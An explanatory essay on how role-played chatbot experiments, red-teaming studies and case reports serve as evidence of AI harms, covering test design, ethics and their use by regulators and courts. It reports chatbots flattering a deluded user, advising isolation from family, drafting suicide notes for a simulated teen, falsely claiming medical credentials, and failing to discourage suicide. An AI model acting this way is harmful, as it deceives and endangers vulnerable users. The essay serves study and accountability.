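Clinicians usually have no video to sell and can't choose how a patient's illness develops, but readers still have to trust their account. Retraction Watch's *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report* concerns a report about a breastfed baby who died of opioid poisoning. The first author, the pharmacologist Gideon Koren, used the case for years to argue that codeine taken by a mother could kill her infant. *The Lancet* retracted the report after a former student of Koren's made new allegations. One dramatic case influenced debate for about two decades before the retraction, which is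 a good reason for someone other than the author to check the patient's records or the chat log early on.

### What a creator can decide before filming

A creator can remove much of this uncertainty by writing a plan before the first conversation. The plan should include the product, subscription, premise, number of conversations, what will count as a failure and when each conversation will end. A creator could, for example, plan 20 new chats and count every one in which ChatGPT advises cutting off the family. The creator should promise to publish the count even if it is zero.

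The plan needs a date that others can verify. Publishing it before the test would provide one, but would also alert the company, which might then change the product. The creator could instead give a copy to an independent researcher or editor, who would release it with the video.

Creators should also count every attempt, including those made off camera, on other accounts or with premises they later abandoned. A sentence in the video's description would be enough: "We tried four characters in 37 conversations, and the chatbot encouraged isolation in six." Creators could also show ten replies picked by a random number generator alongside the ten most alarming ones, to give viewers a sense of what the chatbot was usually like.

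A control persona would help show what the chatbot was responding to. Suppose one character says his family doesn't understand his genius and he wants to spend a month alone in the desert. The control could be a tired accountant who gets on well with his family and wants the same trip. If ChatGPT encourages both in similar terms, its support for the trip is poor evidence that it was reinforcing a delusion, although it may still have missed a warning sign in the first conversation.

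Even ten conversations with each character could be informative. If ChatGPT advised the self-declared genius to stop contacting his family in eight of them, and the accountant in only one, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction only about three times in 1,000. If the counts were eight and seven, the tendency to recommend isolation would look much more general. Weilnhammer and colleagues' study included healthy simulated users for the same kind of comparison.

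Creators who worry that a strict plan would make the video dull and exclude the most interesting discoveries can explore freely first, then use a plan to test what they find. Exploring first leaves room for events like OpenAI replacing GPT-4o halfway through Burback's experiment, which he could not have planned for. If ChatGPT unexpectedly recommends going to the desert in the second week, the creator can film that story, then run 20 new conversations to see how often it gives similar advice, and report all 20.

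## Is it ethical to play a person in crisis for an audience?

An experiment can hurt people even if its creator plans 20 conversations in advance and publishes all of them. It may harm the performer, upset suicidal viewers, ridicule people who have experienced psychosis, or involve relatives who never agreed to take part. The performer sets out to deceive only the chatbot, and that deception is probably the least serious ethical concern.

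### Risks to the performer

Creators have said little publicly about how these experiments affected them. In the Boing Boing writer's judgement, Burback was "deeply affected", mostly without meaning to be, but the article doesn't quote him about it. Wilkins does not mention how Conrad felt after playing a suicidal person for two hours.

The journalist Ryan Broderick used ChatGPT as a therapist for a few weeks while between health insurance plans, and decided that AI therapy ought to be illegal. But Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* quotes him admitting to an urge to tell the chatbot more, and to feeling "weirdly frustrated" when he had nothing left to say. Broderick was discussing real problems, but a performer who improvises for weeks will probably draw on real ones too. Rolling Stone India describes a man called J. who, like some users in the chat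 logs, started out writing fiction with ChatGPT, and whose project turned into a crisis that lasted about a month and a half.

Some of the material is upsetting even to read. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds in conversations with ChatGPT. The group's head, Imran Ahmed, knew that one of these children, a girl, was fictional, but he started crying when he read the suicide notes ChatGPT wrote for her, according to PBS.

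Following a chatbot's advice can also put the performer in physical danger. Burback's baby food was harmless, but sodium bromide would poison even a sceptical performer, as it poisoned the man who used it instead of table salt. Performers can avoid most of this danger by only pretending to follow the advice, because a chatbot usually has no information beyond what the user types. Burback could have told ChatGPT that he had stopped speaking to his brother while still phoning him every evening. The video would have lost some of its best scenes, but it might have been better evidence, since nobody could then blame his unease on weeks of real isolation.

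### Viewers who are already at risk

The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for the media, draws on more than 100 studies of suicide reporting, most of them from high-income countries. Reviews of these studies consistently find that reports of suicides can lead to further suicidal acts. The risk is greater when coverage is prominent or repeated, and when the viewer resembles the person who died. Stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis seem to slightly reduce suicidal thoughts among vulnerable audiences.

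Nobody dies in Conrad's experiment, so we can't assume the video has the same effect as a report of a real death. But the WHO considers its core principles relevant to films and television too, and a suicidal viewer could easily identify with a character who misses their family. Suicidal people may also be more likely than others to click on a video about AI therapists. If one viewer in 20 has had suicidal thoughts in the past year, a video with a million viewers reaches 50,000 such people, far more than will read a red-teaming paper.

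Conrad's video has some clear problems by the WHO's standards. The guide advises against sensational headlines, and Conrad's title says that an AI "therapist" told them to kill, though it also includes the words "Age-Restricted", which may keep some younger viewers away. The guide also warns against presenting suicide as a solution, yet viewers learn that the Character.AI therapist could not give a reason why Conrad shouldn't join their family in heaven. Conrad usefully points out that a real therapist would step in at that moment, but the video would be better if it also explained what a good crisis worker would say.

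News coverage can repeat the harm. Wilkins's headline mentions a "killing spree", and the article reprints another chatbot's answer naming a tall structure, although the WHO asks reporters to leave out such locations. That answer came from a Stanford study, so researchers also have to decide whether to include such details when they publish examples.

The WHO's guide is about suicide, so its evidence is of little use in judging whether Burback's video could encourage delusions. A more plausible danger is that a lonely viewer copies the experiment without a friend watching or a planned end date.

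### Mockery and stereotypes

Tinfoil and rock worship are part of an old comic stereotype of madness. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), the version in force when Burback and Conrad made their videos, journalists should avoid stereotyping and "pandering to lurid curiosity". Burback could reply that the joke is on ChatGPT, which agreed with something no sensible listener would believe. This is a fair defence of the opening conversation but a weaker one of the tinfoil scenes, where viewers laugh at the man wearing it.

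The stereotype may also stop people from recognising their own situation. Brooks, whose chat logs Steven Adler studied, warned government authorities in Canada and the United States about cybersecurity threats he thought he had discovered. Michigan Public (2026) quotes him calling the experience "the most traumatic thing in my life". Someone in his position could watch Burback pray to a rock and feel reassured that their own discovery was nothing like that. A plainer account can have the opposite effect. Brooks's published story helped another man recognise his own delusion.

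Real experiences vary much more than comic portrayals suggest. In Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues' *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, one person refuses to give up chatbots because they are too useful for work, while another describes the Tao speaking directly to them. For such a mixed group, the researchers want clearer terms than the colloquial "psychosis".

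People who have been through a delusional spiral could warn a creator about stereotypes and unrealistic messages. Companies may not be consulting them either. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatric researcher Hamilton Morrin welcomes OpenAI's plans to detect distress better, but says that people with experience of severe mental illness still don't seem to be involved in the work.

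Performances can also make real crises harder to recognise. The Daily Dot reports that when a technology investor posted a video about ChatGPT, some viewers could not tell whether he was performing or in crisis. Many urged understanding and intervention. If staged breakdowns become popular, viewers may be slower to help someone in a real crisis. Creators should label the role-play throughout the video, because short clips often circulate without the introduction.

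### Whom does the performer deceive?

Undercover reporters lie to people, who may confide in them or lose their jobs as a result. Rosenhan's pseudopatients lied to hospital staff and lived for weeks among real patients. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code, journalists should avoid undercover methods unless open methods will not yield information vital to the public.

A performer who lies to a chatbot does not betray anyone's trust. No one has shown that chatbots have interests a lie could damage. The companies offer them to millions of strangers whose stories they cannot check, so Conrad is more like a mystery shopper than a spy. Even if the code's rule applied, these experiments would probably satisfy it, because if Conrad had told the chatbot that a journalist was only pretending to be suicidal, its replies would no longer have shown how it treats someone who seems sincere.

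Andrea Carson and Denis Muller's *Is It Ever OK for Journalists to Lie to Get a Story?* (Global Investigative Journalism Network) offers a stricter test for deceiving people. Its six questions include whether the information is vital, whether deception was the only way to get it, whether there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, and whether the journalist told the audience about the deception. Carson and Muller use the test to defend the undercover operation against Cambridge Analytica, a firm that interfered in elections, but not Al Jazeera's infiltration of the National Rifle Association.

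Conrad would do well on most of these questions, because Replika's chief executive had made a specific claim about suicidal users and the audience knew that Conrad was acting. Burback would have more trouble showing that deception was necessary, since real users had already described similar conversations to the press.

The experiment can still affect other people. ChatGPT told Burback to stop sharing his location with his twin brother, who could have been badly frightened if he knew nothing about the video. Miller does not say whether the brother knew. A performer who reported an invented threat to the government would waste officials' time, and one who called a crisis line in character could keep a suicidal caller waiting. Secret filming may break privacy laws, according to the Online News Association's *Concealing your identity as a journalist*. Naming the users who created the Character.AI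 characters, as Hengesbach and Winters did, helps others find the characters but could expose private hobbyists to abuse.

The performer owes more honesty to the audience than to the chatbot. Under the SPJ code, journalists should label re-enactments and take special care not to misrepresent a story when promoting it. Burback's title, *ChatGPT made me delusional*, is a causal claim that acting out a delusion cannot support, although many viewers will take it as a joke. Journalists should also let those they criticize respond, as Hepburn did, but it is unclear whether Burback or Conrad contacted any of the companies.

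This code is voluntary, and the version members approved in October 2026 still does not define who counts as a journalist, according to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). In CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), Chris Vaccaro, then the society's president, says it could apply to "everybody creating content". Liz Kelly Nelson, who founded an organisation for independent creator journalists, doubts that the code is still relevant, because audiences have turned away from established media. She may be right about its influence, but if viewers have moved to creators because they trust them more, creators have more reason to be honest about what they staged.

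### Why nobody may review the experiment

In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule sets the main standards for research on people. It applies to systematic work meant to produce general knowledge, and it protects living people whom researchers study by interacting with them or using private information that identifies them. Lee, the man who believed in a simulation, is fictional, so a researcher who plays him may need no ethics review. The rule also excludes journalism about particular individuals, and it normally wouldn't cover a YouTuber with no university or federal funding. Rules in other countries also mainly protect the people whom researchers study.

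| Method | Whose private life is involved | Usual safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Study of real chat logs | The users and everyone they wrote about | Ethics approval and de-identification |
| Clinical case report | The patient and often relatives | The patient's consent |
| Role-play by researchers | Usually nobody's, if the persona is invented | Often no ethics review |
| Creator-led immersive experiment | The performer and anyone on camera | None required beyond ordinary law and platform rules |

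*DelusionEval* replayed logs with identifying details removed, but an old friend might still recognise someone from a distinctive story. Users who agree to share their own words also cannot consent on behalf of the relatives they complained about.

Case reports have a similar weakness. Hospitals often do not count a report on one patient as research, but medical journals generally expect the patient's consent. The Danish student was still psychotic when he left hospital and knew how to hide it, so any consent he signed that day might have meant little. Someone who knew a medical worker whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier could recognize Ms. A despite her pseudonym.

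Under these rules, if a university researcher asked Burback every day how strongly he believed that ChatGPT cared about him, his reactions would become better evidence, but he would also become a research subject and the study would probably need review. Without the daily question, he could spend the same weeks alone in the desert without having to notify an ethics board. Boards also focus on the people taking part, so even a full review might do little to protect a suicidal viewer.

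### Should creators leave this to trained testers?

Somebody will be the first to discuss suicide with each new chatbot, and it is better if that person isn't suicidal. The Swiss clinic that had its staff play patients used similar reasoning. A creator can test a product the week it launches and warn the public within days, whereas researchers may take months and often test the API version rather than the consumer app.

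This argument is weaker for Burback than it would be for someone testing a new product. By the time his video appeared, OpenAI had already conceded the problem, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had published its tests. Burback mainly added an audience and a vivid demonstration, which have some value because few of the people at risk will read a technical report. But Brooks also reached the public, by describing what had really happened to him. A story of recovery like his is closer to what the WHO encourages.

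Trained testers can also get striking results with much less immersion. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, reports that the center's researchers used 20 predetermined prompts for each of three invented teenagers, and that ChatGPT gave harmful advice about half the time. Testers with a fixed set of prompts also know when the work will end. Still, Ahmed's tears suggest that professional experience does not prevent distress, and even a professional may work without a team, as Clark seems to have done.

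Some of these tests should remain open to people who aren't professionals. Almost anyone can ask a chatbot ten questions about stopping medication and report the answers, with little danger to themselves. The case for trained testers is much stronger when an experiment lasts for weeks, deals with suicide or requires the performer to be alone. A creator planning an experiment like that should bring in a clinician or leave it to a team that has one.

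### Safeguards for creators

The creator should write a stop rule before sending the first message, because a performer who is becoming absorbed is a poor judge of when to quit. The rule could end the experiment after a fixed number of days, after two nights of bad sleep, or the first time the performer opens the app for comfort off camera. People with a history of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts should not take the role, though they could be excellent advisers.

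An outside observer who earns no money from the video should read the log every day, talk to the performer off camera and have the power to stop the experiment. Brooks fully lost his conviction only after he checked ChatGPT's claims with Gemini and eventually got the answer that they were impossible. An observer could give the performer a second opinion on the first day.

A clinician can check the persona for realism, suggest warning signs for the stop rule and review the final edit. The WHO expects media organisations to provide debriefing and mentoring for staff who cover suicide. An independent YouTuber has no employer to provide this, so they should book a session with a therapist and tell relatives the plan before filming starts. The performer should never contact emergency services, crisis lines or government offices in character.

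If the video deals with suicide, the creator should give crisis information at the start, which the WHO prefers to giving it at the end. One or two services are better than a long list, which can overwhelm people. An international audience may need a service that people can reach from other countries. The creator should also moderate the comments or turn them off.

Creators should not publish instructions that could help someone hurt themselves or others. They can report that a chatbot described a method without showing the reply or reading it aloud. The SPJ code encourages journalists to provide source material, so creators should mark these cuts in the published transcript and give the complete version to an independent researcher. They should also send the complete version to the company before releasing the video so that the company can fix the fault, but only after finishing any repeat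 conversations, because an earlier fix could change the results.

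## What have regulators and courts done with such evidence, and what do their rules allow?

American regulators already use role-played tests of chatbots, though seldom ones by YouTubers. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. Their letter cites reporting on Meta by the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. The *Journal*'s reporters had posed as minors in conversations with Meta's chatbots. Reuters had obtained internal Meta rules that let the chatbots "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Those written rules were probably harder for Meta to dismiss as a malfunction than a few test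 conversations would have been.

### The letter about "delusional outputs"

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025; the first number comes from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025). They define a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including any in which the chatbot presents itself as human. This definition is much broader than delusion reinforcement. It covers even a wrong date for a battle, so a count of such outputs would provide little evidence about psychosis.

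The letter relies on both real users' conversations and role-played tests. It quotes seven chatbot replies from press reports about real people, including ChatGPT's reply to Brooks, "No, I'm not roleplaying—and you're not hallucinating this". It also cites the case report on the man who poisoned himself with bromide.

The role-played material is harder to spot. In their letter, the attorneys general list disturbing conversations between Character.AI's chatbots and accounts registered to children, and describe them as ones "that parents have publicly reported". Most come from a study by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, whose adult researchers posed as the children. Their tests are good evidence of what Character.AI's chatbots would write to a child's account, but someone who read only the letter would think real children had received these messages.

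None of the letter's 48 footnotes cites a creator's video, but some of its demands would make independent tests easier. The attorneys general want companies to let academics and civil society groups test new models before release "without retaliation" and publish the results without the company's approval.

### Florida's complaint

Florida signed that letter and sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also uses both kinds of evidence. Much of the complaint concerns real users, such as Brooks and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. It cites Steven Adler's finding that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their communications and flattered him in 91 per cent.

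The role-played evidence includes Clark's three teenagers and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests by researchers "posing as teens". The complaint also describes a study in which "a researcher posed as a teenage girl" who heard voices and wanted to go into the woods. The chatbot called the trip a fun adventure for "just the two of us". But the complaint does not identify the chatbot, so this reply is not evidence about ChatGPT.

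Clark's results have a similar problem. The complaint reports that chatbots "including ChatGPT" supported a depressed girl's plan to spend a month alone in her bedroom 90 per cent of the time. This means nine of ten chatbots each agreed once, not that ChatGPT agreed in nine of ten conversations. The complaint gives the results for four of Clark's six plans and leaves out cocaine use, which no chatbot supported. Lawyers choose striking material too, though OpenAI's lawyers will have good reason to point out what is missing.

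No video creator's experiment appears in the complaint's factual allegations. The closest example is an article by Mark Follman, a *Mother Jones* journalist who simulated planning a mass shooting. The complaint quotes ChatGPT telling him that a certain rifle "could be a great choice for your needs", then describes a real gunman's conversation in the same sentence. The only sign that Follman was pretending is the title of his article, which appears in a footnote.

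Burback's video had been public for about seven months by then. Florida probably had little use for it, because the state had conversations from users who really were deluded or suicidal and came to harm. Prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs of the gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General.

### Eight more states, Congress and the FTC

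Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. The states filed separately but share counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found "large identical passages" in the complaints, so we should not count them as eight independent investigations.

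Iowa's petition draws on real users' cases. It cites lawsuits by parents who say that ChatGPT "encouraged their minor child to commit suicide", and by other parents whose son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had called safe (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). No jury has yet accepted the allegations in those lawsuits, so citing them adds less evidence than the chat logs would.

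Congress has heard both kinds of evidence. Moore and colleagues count five hearings on chatbots and mental health in 2025. At a Senate hearing that September, Adam Raine's father and other parents described their children's conversations, and a witness from the advocacy group Common Sense Media described tests with teenagers' accounts. In November, a House subcommittee heard from clinicians, including John Torous. Congress can hear from almost anyone because a hearing doesn't settle whether a company broke the law.

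In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls "the effects of AI chatbots on children". The commission ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they test their chatbots and watch for harm. Because it was asking the companies for evidence, it did not have to prove anything with role-played tests or users' logs. *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reports that a coalition of states similarly asked OpenAI for documents in June 2026.

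### Why an inquiry needs less proof than a verdict

A regulator can make two mistakes: it can act against a harmless product or ignore a harmful one. Suppose acting wrongly costs a, ignoring a real problem costs b, and the probability that the problem is real is p. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring the problem is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p · b > (1 − p) · a, so p > a / (a + b)

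If a demand for documents would cost a company $1 million and missing a real fault would cost the public $49 million, the demand is worthwhile once the probability of a fault passes 2 per cent. In ordinary civil trials, courts treat wrongly blaming a company and wrongly clearing it as about equally bad, so they require a probability above one half, which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent defendant is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

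The same video can therefore be sufficient evidence for one decision but not for another. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a chatbot often encourages isolation, then sees a video with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a probability of about 17 per cent. That easily justifies asking for the company's records, but it is far too low to prove the claim in court.

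Judges do not calculate like this, but the legal standards follow a similar pattern.

| Decision | What the regulator needs to show | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Usually little more than a reason to look | One creator's video, transcript or case report |
| Demand company data | The request is lawful, relevant and not too vague or burdensome | A video or small red-teaming study that shows which records to ask for |
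| Order a test | A legal power to do so, a credible risk and a test suited to it | Repeated failures in a red-teaming study |
| Set a product rule | A reasoned basis, often including how common the problem is | Red-teaming studies and company data for frequency; case reports for severity |
| Find liability | Every element of the legal claim, usually on the balance of probabilities | Depends on the claim |

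The Supreme Court has long allowed federal agencies to investigate on mere suspicion, or simply to make sure that a company is obeying the law. A company can challenge a demand for data, but a court will normally enforce it if the agency has authority over the subject and the information is reasonably relevant. Burback's video could help a regulator write a better demand, such as one for data on how often GPT-4o advised users to cut off their families and whether the rate fell after the switch to GPT-5.

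Regulators can order a company to produce documents more easily than they can order it to run tests. In their December letter, the attorneys general could only request safety tests and outside audits. To compel them, a regulator generally needs a specific law, a settlement or a court order. It also has to describe the test precisely enough for the company to know whether it has complied. A red-teaming study with published prompts and a scoring rule is a much better model for such a test than a film.

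The law expressly requires evidence of frequency for some product rules. Before the FTC proposes a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice under its main consumer protection power, it needs reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and one shocking conversation does not show that. Legislators do not need such evidence and can pass a law after watching a single video, although a court may later strike it down on other grounds.

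Liability depends on what the company is accused of doing. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots were "posing as doctors", as CNN (2026) reports. In such a case, a role-played test can be direct evidence, because a chatbot that claims to have a medical licence makes a false claim whether or not the user is ill. Hengesbach and Winters documented similar claims on the same platform. Character.AI replied that it had taken "robust steps" to make clear that its characters are not real, so a court would also have to consider the warnings it gave users.

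A claim that a chatbot injured someone requires much more evidence, because the injured person usually has to show that such replies can cause this kind of harm and that they did so in this case. A performance cannot show this, so the person needs their own chat logs and medical records, and an expert who can address other explanations for the harm.

States can avoid part of this difficulty by suing over unfair business practices. The Florida Attorney General quotes a test under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is also, for example, unethical, oppressive or "substantially injurious to consumers". Florida could argue that releasing a product with too little safety testing is unfair, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular person's psychosis. It would still need evidence of harm to show substantial injury.

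### How Italy acted on tests of Replika

Evidence can change as a case proceeds, as one in Italy shows. In February 2023, the country's data protection authority cited press reports and tests of Replika when it ordered the app's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Anyone with a phone could confirm in a few minutes that the app had no real age check and did not shut out users who said they were minors.

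In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. By then, the case rested on how the company handled personal data, including having no valid legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks. The authority could establish these failings from documents and the sign-up process, without deciding whether a conversation with Replika had made anyone ill. Conrad's video about the same app would have been more useful for the emergency order than for the fine.

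### Getting a conversation into court

U.S. federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence. The state suits against OpenAI fall under each state's rules, which are mostly similar.

The rule on authentication sets a low standard. Whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. Burback could testify that he typed the messages and that the screen recordings are accurate. OpenAI could argue that the film leaves out important replies, and the jury would decide how much that matters.

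A full transcript is easier to defend because OpenAI may have its own copy, which a party to the lawsuit can demand. If the two match, it is hard to argue that the transcript was forged. Researchers can similarly support a red-teaming study with saved replies, dates and model labels.

Edited videos face two more obstacles. If one side shows the jury part of a recording, the other side can insist that the jury also see any other part needed for fairness. OpenAI could use this rule to show sensible replies that a creator had cut, if someone had kept them. A judge can also exclude evidence if its unfair emotional effect substantially outweighs its value as proof. A judge would be much more likely to exclude the scenes of Burback in tinfoil than his chat log, because the scenes could turn a jury against OpenAI while proving little.

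Hearsay is a statement that a person makes outside the current trial or hearing and that someone offers to prove that the statement is true. A chatbot's reply usually falls outside this definition. The chatbot is not a person, and a lawyer who shows the jury a reply saying that Burback was a baby genius wants to prove only that ChatGPT wrote it, not that it is true.

By contrast, a lawyer who wants the jury to believe the creator's narration, such as a claim that the chatbot failed on the first attempt or that the creator was shaken for weeks, will generally have to call the creator as a witness. OpenAI's lawyers could then ask about discarded conversations, sponsors and anything else the film left out, which may be the best chance anyone gets to find out how many attempts the creator made.

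A real user's messages can serve several purposes as evidence. If Ms. A had sued, her message about being short of sleep could have helped show what information ChatGPT had about her when it replied, whether or not the message was true. Her lawyer could also have offered it as proof that she was short of sleep, but would then have needed an exception to the hearsay rule. The rule has exceptions for a person's description of their current state and for what patients tell doctors to get treatment. A published case report is also hearsay if a lawyer offers it as proof of its contents, so the clinician may have to testify.

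### What counts as reliable expertise?

A jury can read a transcript without help, but it needs an expert to explain what 200 transcripts show about a chatbot in general. Under the federal rule on expert evidence, the party calling the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony probably rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have considered whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether experts generally accept it, along with its known or potential error rate and the standards that control its use.

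A creator's claim that "ChatGPT makes people delusional" would do badly on nearly all of these criteria. No one knows how often talking to a chatbot until something alarming happens misrepresents how it usually behaves. The creator could still testify as an ordinary witness about what appeared on the screen.

Red-teaming studies can do much better, but a lawyer could find weaknesses in all of them. For example, Clark apparently scored every reply alone, and one person scored most of the replies to Lee. Researchers also disagree about what a good reply is, which matters in states that focus on whether experts in the field generally accept a method.

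Studies that use an LLM judge can at least measure its mistakes. The one that Moore and colleagues used agreed with human labels 77.9 per cent of the time. This is a known error rate, but a court would want to know which way the errors go. Suppose the judge mislabels 22.1 per cent of harmful replies and the same share of harmless ones. If a chatbot gives harmful replies 5 per cent of the time, the measured rate will be

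0.05 × 0.779 + 0.95 × 0.221 ≈ 0.25

The study would then report five times as much harm as there was. Moore and colleagues chose their scoring cut-offs to avoid false accusations, so their study probably overstates harm by less than this. But the judge was far more accurate for some kinds of behaviour than for others. An expert who relies on the study in court should therefore give false-positive and false-negative rates for the specific behaviour at issue rather than one overall figure.

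If a lawyer offers a test to show what happened to a particular person, courts also require the test conditions to be substantially similar to those the person experienced. A study of GPT-4o through the API would be open to challenge if the person had used the app, because the model behaved better in the app in the Princeton audit. Judges are usually less strict if the lawyer uses the test only to illustrate a general property of the product, such as how longer conversations can weaken its safeguards.

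### How companies object

Companies often argue that the tester used the product in a way that normal people don't. In 2024, OpenAI told the court in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times* that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. The same objection would apply to a creator who spent weeks looking for one alarming reply.

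This objection works well against a claim about frequency, but it is weaker if the company has promised that something will not happen. In many states, product makers must also consider foreseeable misuse. OpenAI can hardly call conversations with distressed people unforeseeable when it publishes estimates of their weekly number. If a company says that a failure is extremely rare, the regulator can ask for the records behind that statement, since only the company can count conversations across all its users.

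OpenAI complained that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts and had broken its terms of use by doing so. It cited those terms again in November 2025, in reply to the Raine family's lawsuit, arguing that Adam was not allowed to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent or to get around its safety measures. It added that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Breaching a company's terms may give it grounds to close a tester's account, but it does not normally make a transcript inadmissible in a civil case. The terms also do not bind a state that never agreed to them. They can still affect who is to blame for an injury, because a jury may consider how the person used the product. The 100 referrals belong in evidence alongside the harmful replies, because a jury that saw only one or the other would be misled.

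Companies also point to safeguards they have added. In response to Florida's suit, OpenAI described "an age prediction tool" and said that it gives users a more protective version when it is not confident of their age, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the free version has no age verification "whatsoever". Investigators could help settle what happens in practice with role-played tests, for example by opening 100 free accounts, writing as 13-year-olds and counting how many receive the protective version.

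The objection that a test used an outdated model is weaker when a case concerns people who used that model. Florida says that Raine, Brooks and several other people in its complaint used GPT-4o. If the question is whether OpenAI should pay for what happened to them, GPT-4o is the right model to examine, not a newer one. Under the federal rules, a company's later improvements to a chatbot generally cannot be used to prove that the earlier version was defective.

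If a state wants a court to change how ChatGPT works from now on, evidence about a retired model is much weaker. Moore and colleagues replayed real users' conversations and found delusional behaviour in 15.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies, compared with 50.3 per cent of GPT-4o's. OpenAI could cite that drop, and the state could answer that 15.6 per cent is still far from zero, even in passages chosen for being difficult. But GPT-5.4 is no longer new, so the state would do better to run the same test on whichever model is in the app when it goes to court.
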